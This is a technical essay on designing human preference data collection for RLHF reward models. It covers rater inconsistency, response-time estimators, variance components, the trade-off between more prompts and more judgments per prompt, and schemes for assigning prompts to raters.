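The coin-flip explanation is a serious possibility. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that many recorded judgments don't reflect a stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

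PRISM contains some accidental repeats, in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for being inconsistent and classified them partly by their content, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

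Random answers would do little harm to the harmonic estimator. A person who picks A half the time gets an expected estimate of zero, which is reasonable for someone with no preference, so their answers only add noise. Biased answers are worse, because if people without an opinion tend to choose the longer response, repeated judgments will yield a very precise estimate of that habit, which will be mistaken for a preference.

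Ghafouri and colleagues found this kind of lean in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

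### Can similar prompts replace exact repeats?

Asking about similar prompts would make earlier answers harder to recall, but wording can change the judgment. PluriHarms has three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

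If preferences vary between similar prompts, pooling those prompts brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a person chooses A 95 percent of the time with one wording and 50 percent with another. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0, which average 1.47. If each repeat uses one of the two wordings at random, the person chooses A 72.5 percent of the time overall, and adding repeats moves the estimate toward 0.97, not 1.47. Similar prompts are therefore a reasonable substitute for exact repeats only where wording makes little difference. A developer could check this by giving some raters exact repeats and others reworded ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend small sets of repeated items, and note that in widely used datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

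### Using response times

Response times can show how strong a preference is without asking the rater again. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. It describes a person's evidence as a quantity that starts at zero and moves randomly, but drifts toward the response they value more. The drift speed, v, is the utility gap. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b.

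The chance of choosing A in this model is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b. The model also predicts decision time. A larger gap produces faster drift and a quicker choice, with an average decision time of (b/v) × tanh(bv), or b² for someone who is indifferent.

In the earlier example with β = 10, the boundary is 5. The mild group, with a gap of −0.2, takes 19.0 units of time on average, and the strong group, with a gap of 0.5, takes 9.9. The average over everyone is 15.4. A second population, in which everyone valued A 0.0125 below B, produced the same vote. Its average time would be 25.0, so average time distinguishes the two populations.

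To estimate the average utility gap, Echenique and colleagues count each choice of A as positive and each choice of B as negative, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. For a boundary of 1, where an indifferent person takes 1 unit of time on average, the weights are:

| Response time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

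They prove that this average is correct for any distribution of preferences, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. When raters judge different pairs, an ordinary linear regression on the weighted choices recovers the average preference if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses drift-diffusion response times to make up for the limits of binary choices, but it assumes that the boundary is known and that there are several raters of each type.

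### The shared boundary

Echenique and colleagues estimate the boundary from the fastest responses, because very quick decisions become rarer as the boundary rises. Let L(λ) be the average of exp(−λ × response time) over all choices. For large λ, only the fastest choices contribute much, and:

b ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

This method requires everyone to have the same boundary, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing. If boundaries vary, a basic estimate of the boundary approaches the lowest one in the population. The method then wrongly treats a cautious person's slow answer as a weak preference, and if cautious people tend to favor B, the average shifts toward A. One choice per person is not enough to learn individual boundaries, but a developer can estimate separate ones for recorded groups, such as different tasks or interfaces. The repeated-comparison methods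 similarly assume a single known β for everyone.

Reading time is probably a bigger obstacle. Two 500-word responses take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, while the decision may take a few seconds. Even a constant delay, if uncorrected, makes the boundary estimate grow without limit as data accumulate. Echenique and colleagues derive a correction for a constant delay, but reading time varies with the responses and the reader. They suggest including response length among the features that determine drift, but doing so treats slow reading as a weaker preference. They leave random or individual delays for later work.

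### How well do response times work?

In simulations based on the drift-diffusion model, the new estimator's error kept falling with more data, while the error of a Bradley–Terry fit leveled off. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so this result mainly confirms the mathematics.

The test on real people used choices about money. In each trial, a participant chose between a reward of 10 after a delay of 1 to 365 days and a smaller reward the same day. In total, 98 people made 13,793 choices, or about 140 each. Echenique and colleagues fitted each participant's preferences separately, averaged them, and tried to recover the direction of this average from samples of anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The angular error fell from about 6.5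 degrees to 3.6. This is a real improvement, but the estimate from choices alone was already close, and each decision involved two numbers and a delay rather than pages of text. The standard datasets of language-model preferences don't record response times, so they can't support a comparable test.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on weaker assumptions. Response times also depend on a rater's speed and the difficulty of the task, so the method uses only their order within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one rater. It trains a reward model to give larger score differences to the faster choices in each group. In simulations where groups differed in speed, it needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match a standard Bradley–Terry model. The language-model experiment used agreement between raters as the signal of preference strength, not response times.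 Comparing one rater's response times also requires several judgments from that person, so it loses the main advantage of Echenique and colleagues' method, which needs only one.

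## With a fixed budget, should one buy more prompts or more judgments per prompt?

Buying more prompts is usually better for estimating an average over many prompts, though the number of different raters can matter more than the number of prompts or of judgments per prompt. If the goal is to estimate the share of people who prefer a response on one particular prompt, it is better to buy more judgments of that prompt.

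### Where the error in an average comes from

Educational researchers use generalizability theory to compare such designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes the theory as a way to assess how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalizes to other conditions the researcher would find equally acceptable. To do this, researchers split each score into parts. In Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, an essay score is a grand mean plus seven uncorrelated effects, for the student, the essay topic, the rater and their combinations.

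A preference judgment needs fewer parts. Count a judgment as 1 if the rater prefers model A's response and 0 if they prefer model B's:

judgment = overall share + prompt effect + rater effect + residual

The prompt effect is positive on prompts where A does better than usual, and the rater effect is positive for people who choose A more than most. The residual contains both random error and the rater's particular tastes on that prompt, and a single answer from the rater can't separate the two. The variance components are V(prompt), V(rater) and V(residual).

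Now suppose N prompts each receive K judgments, and R raters share the work equally. In the average of all N × K judgments, each prompt effect appears K times and so has a weight of 1/N. The N prompt effects together contribute N × V(prompt)/N², or V(prompt)/N. Each rater effect has a weight of 1/R, so the raters contribute V(rater)/R. Each residual appears only once. Because the effects are uncorrelated, their contributions add up:

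variance of the mean = V(prompt)/N + V(rater)/R + V(residual)/(N × K)

The formula assumes that the prompts and raters are random samples and that raters' tastes don't affect which prompts they judge. It measures only random error, so it does not account for the bias that arises when people who like brevity judge most of the coding prompts.

Suppose the variance components are 0.04 for prompts, 0.02 for raters and 0.19 for the residual. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly. The share preferring A then has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, and the rate at which each person chooses A has a standard deviation of 14 points across raters. The table shows four ways to allocate 6,000 judgments, with the contributions to the variance in millionths.

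| Design | Prompts | Raters | Residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 prompts judged once, 600 raters | 7 | 33 | 32 | 0.0085 |
| 600 prompts judged ten times, 600 raters | 67 | 33 | 32 | 0.0115 |
| 6,000 prompts judged once, 60 raters | 7 | 333 | 32 | 0.0193 |
| 6,000 prompts judged once, 6,000 raters | 7 | 3 | 32 | 0.0065 |

Cutting the number of prompts to a tenth raises the standard error by about a third, while cutting the number of raters to a tenth more than doubles it. With 60 raters, the standard error can't fall below 0.0183, no matter how many judgments each rater makes. A developer who has hired 60 people and wants a more precise average should therefore recruit more people before buying more prompts or more judgments per prompt.

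### Estimating the components first

The best design depends on the variance components, which a developer must estimate from data. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, distinguishes a G study, which estimates the components, from a D study, which uses them to predict how other designs would perform. For preferences, V(prompt) is the covariance between two people's judgments of the same prompt, and V(rater) is the covariance between one person's judgments of two different prompts. A pilot study therefore needs some prompts judged by several raters and some raters who judge several prompts. If every judgment comes from a new person on a new prompt, the developer can estimate only the total variance of 0.25.

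Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example of a D study based on raters' scores of people's performance on several tasks. The raters hardly differed in severity (a variance component of 0.003), but how well a person did depended heavily on the task (0.493, compared with 0.298 for overall differences between people). With five tasks and three raters, or 15 scores per person, 73 percent of the variation in average scores would reflect stable differences between people. With ten tasks and one rater, the figure would rise to 82 percent with only ten scores per person.

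### When prompts are expensive or fixed

The calculation so far treats a new prompt as free. If it isn't, and the number of raters stays the same, the best number of judgments per prompt is approximately:

K = √((cost of a prompt / cost of a judgment) × V(residual)/V(prompt))

With the components above, K is about 2 if a prompt costs as much as a judgment and about 10 if it costs 20 times as much. If it costs a tenth as much, the formula gives 0.7, so one judgment per prompt is best. Prompts that users have already written cost almost nothing. A medical case written by a specialist, with two long responses to check, could easily cost more than the judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each pair its annotators labeled cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes.

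It also matters whether the prompts are a sample. Suppose a developer has 600 safety tests and wants to know how often people prefer model A on exactly those tests. Prompt effects then add no sampling error, because the developer isn't generalizing to other prompts. With 600 raters and ten judgments per test, the standard error is 0.0081, compared with 0.0115 if the tests were a sample. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* similarly treats AI raters as a random sample if the researcher wants to generalize to other competent models, and as fixed if only those particular models matter.

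### The share on one prompt

For a single prompt, the ranking of the designs reverses. The prompt effect is now part of what we want to estimate, and the error comes from the raters and the residual:

standard error on one prompt = √((V(rater) + V(residual)) / K)

The standard error of each prompt's estimate is about 0.46 with one judgment and 0.14 with ten. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 84 judgments per prompt, so a budget of 6,000 judgments would cover only 71 prompts.

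An analyst can do better than the raw share by combining it with the average over all prompts. In the example, guessing 50 percent for every prompt gives a typical error of 0.20, much smaller than the error from one judgment alone. The best weighted combination of that guess and the raw share has a typical error of 0.18 with one judgment and 0.12 with ten.

A mixed design can serve both purposes. Suppose the 600 raters together judge 5,000 prompts once each and another 100 random prompts ten times each. The simple average of all 6,000 judgments has a standard error of 0.0090, barely worse than the 0.0085 from judging 6,000 prompts once each. With the repeated judgments, one can also estimate V(prompt) and see roughly how divided people are on those 100 prompts.

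### Studies that favor more items

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) tested this choice on ratings of machine translations in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three raters scored every system's version of each document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

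Their measure, stable ranking probability, compares pairs of simulated studies with the same design. It is the share of pairs in which every statistically significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in the other. In both languages, rating n documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice.

How the researchers grouped the translations had a large effect on stability. Giving one rater all the systems' versions of a document roughly doubled stability for German, compared with no grouping. A harsh rater or a difficult document then affects every system, which cancels out much of the error. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from each system, but from different documents, helped less.

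Sharing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for German, but concentrating it on a few raters gave more stable rankings for Chinese. Two Chinese raters tended to agree on the overall ranking of the systems (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on single documents (0.29). The overall ranking was therefore similar whichever raters did most of the work, while dividing the documents into smaller shares added noise. The German raters agreed less overall (0.69) and more on single documents (0.40). Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise.

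A ranking can be stable but inaccurate, because a small group of raters with a shared bias can produce the same wrong ranking every time. The study also used expert raters and did not test more than two ratings per translation.

A mathematical result also supports labeling more items rather than collecting more labels per item. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study a test set used to find the better of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. They assume that each item has a correct label and that each person gives it with a probability above one half. They prove that for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. A numerical search over more than four billion settings suggests that this also holds for small budgets.

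If people label items correctly 80 percent of the time, the majority of three labels is correct 89.6 percent of the time. This improvement makes the better classifier's expected lead on the test 1.32 times as large. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items helps more, because it reduces random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt note exceptions, including cases where unlabeled items are expensive or where label errors systematically favor the worse classifier.

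### Studies that favor more judgments per item

Simulations from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology often support the opposite conclusion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical distributions to existing ratings, such as the Stanford toxicity data, and generated new ratings from those distributions. They then tested which combinations of items and responses per item let them distinguish an artificial model that matched the raters from a slightly distorted one.

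Homan and colleagues found that the answer depended on how they scored the models. When the score was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, more responses per item helped, in some cases up to 100 or more. When the score was the number of items on which one model came closer to the human mean than the other, more items helped. They explain that small changes in two models' errors often don't change which model wins an item, so extra responses stabilize a count of wins less than they stabilize an average distance.

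*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical ratings, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 and up to 500 responses per item. The table shows the smallest budget at which the difference between the models became statistically significant, and the number of responses per item that worked best at that budget. "Accuracy" compares the most common answers, while "total variation" compares the full distributions of answers.

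| Data | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: responses per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code, offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

A small example shows why the two measures differ. Suppose 60 percent of people call a comment toxic, model X calls it toxic 60 percent of the time, and model Y does so 55 percent of the time. If we compare one answer from each model with one person's answer, X matches 52 percent of the time and Y 51 percent, a gap of one point. With very many answers, we can see that X has the right share and Y is off by five points, so a measure based on shares benefits from more responses. But "toxic" is the most common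 answer from both models and from people, so with many responses both models get a perfect accuracy score and the gap disappears.

In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. This is good advice for measuring disagreement, but the largest numbers in the table shouldn't be treated as recommendations, because they leave very few items. A budget of 1,000 responses, at 120 per item, covers only eight comments. For question 3 about the job tweets, the best design for total variation used a single tweet.

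A design this narrow can succeed because the simulation distorts the worse model's answers to the same degree on every item. Real models are better on some topics than others, so a difference found on eight comments may not hold for a ninth. Riley and colleagues used real translations, whose relative quality varied between documents, which is a good reason to include more documents. The simulations also draw as many answers from each model as from the human raters, so raising the number of responses per item also reduces noise in the models' behavior. Collecting more human judgments of a fixed pair of responses does not reduce that noise.

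Even within *Forest vs Tree*, the best number of responses per item depends on the statistic. On the toxicity data, total variation gave the strongest evidence of a difference with 120 responses but the narrowest confidence interval with five.

### Counting people as well as judgments

Both sets of simulations treat every response as if it came from a different person. The later study by Pandita and colleagues drops this assumption by resampling real ratings in three ways. The first draws a set of items and a set of raters, and keeps every rating those raters gave those items. The second draws a new set of raters for each item, which ignores that the same person judged other items. The third draws whole batches of items, then resamples the items and raters within each batch.

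The researchers applied the first two methods to DICES, in which every rater judged every conversation. With 5,000 judgments, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters across conversations and 0.019 when it didn't, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) But when the researchers made the worse model's answers less distorted, getting below 0.05 took 25,000 judgments without tracking, and no budget up to 50,000 was enough with tracking.

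The variance formula helps explain this. Both results at 5,000 judgments used 40 raters for each of 125 conversations. With tracking, the judgments come from only 40 draws of a rater. Without it, each conversation gets 40 new draws, so the simulated data look almost as if 5,000 different people had made the judgments. With the components from the earlier example, the standard error of an average would be 0.029 with tracking and 0.019 without it. An analyst who ignores which rater made each judgment will therefore overstate the precision.

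For the Stanford toxicity data, modeling the batches of 20 comments raised the necessary budget from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. These figures are rough because the researchers tried only a few budgets. Where the figure rose from 500 to 2,500, the true requirement rose from between 250 and 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500, which is an increase by a factor of two to ten.

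Tracking raters can also raise the best number of judgments per item. On DICES, it raised that number from 40 to 100 for the average difference between distributions. When every rater judges every item, as in fully crossed data, the only way to add raters is to collect more judgments per item. In the earlier example, the standard error is 0.058 when 6 raters judge 1,000 prompts each and 0.028 when 60 raters judge 100 prompts each. The gain from more raters outweighs the loss from fewer prompts. Having 600 raters judge 6,000 prompts, with one judgment per prompt, lowers the standard error to 0.0085, but fully crossed data cannot include that design.

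The advice to add items when measuring accuracy is also less settled than *Forest vs Tree* suggests. Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings and found that the best results for accuracy came from 40 responses per item on DICES and 100 on D3code, even without tracking raters. One response per item was still best only on the toxicity data. That dataset has five raters per comment, so drawing 40 responses mostly repeats the same opinions. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, the results looked much more like those for the toxicity data. The small number of raters may therefore have made a single rating look better than it would with a larger pool.

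### What carries over to training a reward model

Most of these results apply only to evaluation. The p-values are for a test comparing two finished models, and Dorner and Hardt state that their theorem concerns classifiers that are already trained. A reward model, by contrast, must learn from some prompts how to score responses to other prompts.

The variance formula partly applies to reward models, because they also pool judgments from many prompts. If 60 people supply the training data, the model learns their average taste, and more prompts won't bring it closer to the population's. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators. With the variance components from the example, a random sample of 20 people would leave a standard error of at least 0.032 in any overall preference, even with unlimited judgments. This matters less if the annotators apply a developer's standards rather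 than represent the public.

Repeated judgments of one prompt also provide partly redundant information. In the example, ten judgments of one prompt by ten different people provide as much information about the overall average as roughly four judgments of separate prompts. The redundancy is smaller if the reward model can predict differences between prompts from their text. If it can predict them perfectly, ten judgments of one prompt are as useful for estimating the average as ten judgments of separate prompts, but they still give the model only one prompt to learn from.

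Research on training classifiers mostly favors single labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that classifiers often became more accurate when trained on noisy single labels. Whether relabeling helped depended on the workers' accuracy, how complex a pattern the classifier could represent, and the budget. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 examples labeled once with 4,000 examples labeled three times and decided by majority vote. Dorner and Hardt cite this work as evidence that single labels are better for fine-tuning language models when the noise is realistic. They also cite an older study of decision trees in which repeated labels worked better when the labels were very noisy.

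Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, show that careless workers can be found with one label per example, which weakens one reason to collect several. Their algorithm trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and trains again with more weight on reliable workers' labels. It needs many labels from each worker. They prove that if workers are reliable enough, labeling more examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times. Their experiments on image classification support this when unlabeled images are nearly free.

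The method assumes every example has a correct label, which makes it risky for preferences. A careful rater who likes detailed answers will often disagree with a model trained mostly on the choices of people who like short ones. The method would treat that rater as unreliable and give less weight to a real minority preference.

Adding more preference pairs also may not help if they are low quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. A model trained on 290,000 pairs, or 1.8 percent of the curated mixture, beat the previous best open reward model, which was much larger. This experiment varied the quality of the pairs, not the number of judgments per pair, so it doesn't show that repeated judgments are better.

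If a developer buys several judgments per prompt, their value depends partly on the training method. According to Dorner and Hardt, some studies find that keeping the labels separate works better than a majority vote, especially when disagreement is common. A majority vote can be safer if the model's assumptions are badly wrong. Separate labels are still better for a reward model meant to reflect divided opinion.

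Nobody appears to have published the most relevant experiment, which would train reward models on the same total number of human preference judgments but vary the number per comparison. The data for a small version exist in MultiPref, where 227 people together supplied four judgments for every comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues randomly kept one of the four to imitate typical RLHF data. A researcher could train one reward model on a single judgment of every comparison and another on all four judgments of a quarter of the comparisons, then test both on new prompts with new raters.

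## Which schemes for assigning prompts to raters work best?

Random assignment is the best default, as long as each rater gets a mix of topics and the pool of prompts is small enough that raters judge some of the same prompts. Other schemes suit narrower purposes. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and arithmetic, because few researchers have directly compared ways of assigning preference judgments.

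### Thirty prompts and 300 raters

The table compares schemes for assigning 30 prompts, in six blocks of five (A to F), to 300 raters who judge ten prompts each. Every scheme collects 3,000 judgments and gives each prompt 100 of them (on average, for random assignment). The schemes differ in how many raters judge both prompts in a given pair, which is called the pair's joint count.

| Scheme | Raters per form | Joint count within a block | Joint count across blocks | Pairs of prompts with no common rater |
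|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate batches (AB, CD, EF) | 100 | 100 | 100 in the same batch, otherwise 0 | 300 of 435 |
| Chain (AB, BC, CD, DE, EF, FA) | 50 | 100 | 50 for neighbors, otherwise 0 | 225 of 435 |
| All 15 pairs of blocks | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Random assignment | 1 | about 31 | about 31 | 0 |

Each rater supplies 45 pairs of judgments (10 × 9 / 2), so every scheme yields 13,500 pairs in total. A scheme can only decide where they go. Random assignment spreads them almost evenly:

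300 × (10 × 9) / (30 × 29) ≈ 31

Under purely random assignment, most prompts would get between 84 and 116 judgments. A developer can ensure that each prompt gets exactly 100 by shuffling the 30 prompts, giving ten to each of three raters, and reshuffling for each new group of three.

The share of raters who prefer response A on a single prompt has a standard error of about 5 points under every scheme. Comparisons between topics depend more on the scheme. Suppose blocks A and B contain coding prompts, and blocks C and D contain medical ones. With the variance components from the budget example (0.02 for raters and 0.19 for the residual), the difference between the two topics' average shares has a standard error of 2.8 points with separate batches and 2.0 with random assignment. Most raters judge both topics under random assignment, so a rater's general tendency to choose response A largely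 cancels out of the difference.

### Joint counts and types of rater

In the earlier example, half the population chose concise answers 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent. Suppose this holds for both coding and medical prompts. The people who prefer concise coding answers may also prefer concise medical answers, or they may prefer detailed ones. Either way, 60 percent of judgments on each prompt favor the concise answer. The two cases differ only in the correlation between a person's coding and medical judgments, which is 0.375 if the same people prefer concise answers on both topics and −0.375 if their preferences reverse.

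Estimating that correlation requires raters who judged both topics. If coding and medicine prompts are in separate batches with different raters, no rater judges both, so the developer can't learn whether a single answer-length setting would suit each user across both topics. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error for one pair of prompts is about 1/√n, where n is the number of raters who judged both prompts. The standard error is therefore about 0.10 with 100 raters, 0.14 with 50, 0.18 with 31 and 0.22 with 20.

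Analysts usually average over many pairs of prompts, in which case the number of raters matters too. If raters are divided among all 15 pairs of blocks, 20 raters judge prompts from both block A and block B, and they supply 500 pairs of judgments. Under random assignment, about 237 raters judge prompts from both blocks, and they supply about 776 pairs.

Some methods look for types of rater directly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) computes how often each pair of raters gave the same label to the same items, groups raters who tend to agree, and takes a majority label within each group. The method can't compare raters from separate batches, because they have no items in common. Under random assignment, two raters in the example share only 3.3 prompts on average, which gives little evidence of whether they are the same type. A rater who likes brevity and one who likes detail agree on only 34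 percent of prompts, but if they shared three prompts, they would still agree on at least two of them 27 percent of the time.

Overlap also falls quickly as the pool of prompts grows. If the 300 raters each drew their ten prompts from a pool of 3,000, an average of 0.003 raters would judge both prompts in a given pair. The analyst would then have to study types of prompt instead of individual prompts, unless the developer set aside a small pool of prompts for measuring differences between people.

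Small teams can avoid the problem of assigning prompts by having every rater judge every prompt. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 47 that gave every item to every annotator and 29 that gave annotators subsets of the items. None of the 47 had more than seven annotators per item.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a balanced alternative for six annotators labeling items from TikTok. The researchers gave each of 950 items to three annotators, rotating through all 20 possible trios, so each pair shared about 190 items. They gave another 3,800 items to one annotator each. One annotator applied the "anti-immigrant" label to 34 to 37 percent of items, while the others applied it to 16 to 29 percent. Differences between items can't explain the gap in the pilot, where all six labeled the same 200 items.

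### Anchor prompts

Anchor prompts go to all or many raters, so that any two raters have judged some of the same prompts. For example, three of the 30 prompts could be anchors, and each rater could judge those three plus seven of the other 27, chosen at random.

| | No anchors | Three anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments per anchor | – | 300 |
| Judgments per ordinary prompt | 100 | 78 |
| Joint count for two ordinary prompts | 31 | 18 |
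| Prompts that two raters share, on average | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The standard error for an ordinary prompt rises from 5.0 to 5.7 points, but every rater is connected to every other, and the correlation between two anchors is estimated from 300 people.

When a developer buys one judgment per prompt, anchors reduce coverage. If 1,000 raters make 100 judgments each, giving everyone the same ten anchors lowers the number of different prompts from 100,000 to about 90,000. Anchors take up a larger share of the judgments when each rater makes few. Five would use about a quarter of the 19 comparisons that the median PRISM rater made. Giving the anchors to only a random tenth of raters preserves more coverage and is enough to study how tastes vary, but it doesn't link all raters through shared prompts.

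Anchors can also preserve some overlap among all raters when a collection falls behind schedule. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments with unstated parts. The researchers planned for five annotators to label every tweet, but two could label only a reference set and their own portions. All five labeled the 186 tweets in the reference set, and every other tweet still got at least three labels.

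Anchors differ from golden questions, which companies use to check whether raters are making an effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. In the paper's experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behavior better than standard attention checks.

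Questions used to detect careless raters should have answers that careful raters almost always agree on. If careful raters give the expected answer 95 percent of the time and careless ones flip a coin, 99 percent of careful raters and 5 percent of careless ones will get at least eight out of ten right. If careful raters split 60 to 40, the same test barely distinguishes them from coin-flippers. An anchor for finding types of rater should instead be divisive, so a developer shouldn't remove people for giving the less common answer to it. Coyne lists removing raters who give unexpected answers among the choices that RLHF designers must make, and notes that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all.

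### One topic per rater, or several?

Survey designers have tested whether each block should cover a single topic. Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf (2025), in *Composition of core modules and item allocation in split questionnaire designs*, used answers from 4,061 people in the German Internet Panel, an online survey. The answers covered 11 demographic questions and five sets of ten questions, one each on personality, activities in organizations and lobbying, and two on German politics.

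For each scheme, the researchers ran 1,023 simulations. In each one, they drew 2,000 people, divided the topic questions into five modules, and kept each person's answers to a common core and three random modules. They deleted the other answers, about a third of the data, and filled the gaps by multiple imputation. They then compared the estimates with the results for all 4,061 people.

The modules either covered one topic each or mixed topics at random. The core contained either the demographic questions alone or those plus one key question from each topic, chosen for its high correlation with the topic's other questions. The researchers estimated the share of people giving each of 268 answers and averaged each estimate's error over the simulations. With single-topic modules, 32.5 percent of these average errors exceeded a quarter of a percentage point with the smaller core, compared with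 24.6 percent with the larger one. With random modules, the figures were 13.4 and 14.2 percent, so the larger core made almost no difference.

If all ten lobbying questions are in one module, a person who isn't assigned that module answers none of them, so their answers must be imputed from weakly related topics. The larger core adds only one related answer. With random modules, a person who isn't assigned a particular lobbying question still answers five or six of the other nine, on average.

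*Imputation of Missing Data From Split Questionnaire Designs in Social Surveys* (Axenfeld, 2023) also examined 3,675 correlations between questions, and single-topic modules again did worse overall. Peytchev found no visible benefit from splitting up topics in a survey of college graduates. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most errors in the German simulations were small under every scheme, and single-topic modules mainly increased the number of large errors.

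This evidence suggests giving each rater a mix of prompts on different topics, such as coding and medicine, rather than a packet on one topic. But it applies to preference data only by analogy. The advantage in the German evidence comes from using some answers to predict others, so it depends on judgments being more strongly correlated within topics than between them. If the developer only wants to estimate the share of raters who prefer each response to a prompt, and assigns packets at random, the estimate is unbiased with either kind of packet.

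A better reason to mix topics is that it keeps raters' tastes from determining which topics they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment supports this more directly, though it used synthetic labels.

Axenfeld and colleagues point out that a survey can mix topics without jumping between them, because modules determine which questions a person gets, not their order. They worked with existing answers, so they could not test how people would react to either kind of questionnaire.

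### Balancing groups of raters

Random assignment balances groups of raters across prompts only on average. A developer who knows the groups in advance can stratify by assigning prompts separately within each group, so that every prompt gets the same mix of raters.

With 100 raters drawn at random from the population that is half brevity lovers and half detail lovers, the share choosing the concise answer has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Drawing exactly 50 from each group reduces it to 3.9, and random sampling would need 60 percent more judgments to match that. Balancing the groups doesn't help if the recorded groups have the same preferences, and age or country may predict preferences poorly. When each prompt gets only one judgment, the developer can still balance the groups within each topic.

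Estimates for small groups remain imprecise. If 60 of the 300 raters belong to a minority, each prompt gets 20 judgments from them, and the standard error of the share of the minority preferring a given response is about 11 points. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of variation between annotators, notes that matching the population's demographics takes many annotators per batch or item, and suggests that datasets rarely do so because of the cost. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a related approach that selects annotators to represent the range of views in a population rather than for their accuracy.

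### Fatigue and dropout

Rotating the order of blocks to offset fatigue takes more forms with six blocks than with the five in NCES's *Student Booklet Spiral Design*. With all 15 pairs, each block appears in five forms, so it can't come first in exactly half of them. The developer would have to use each pair in both orders, which makes 30 forms with ten raters each. Shuffling the order separately for each rater is simpler. To keep topics together, the developer can shuffle the topics and then the prompts within each one.

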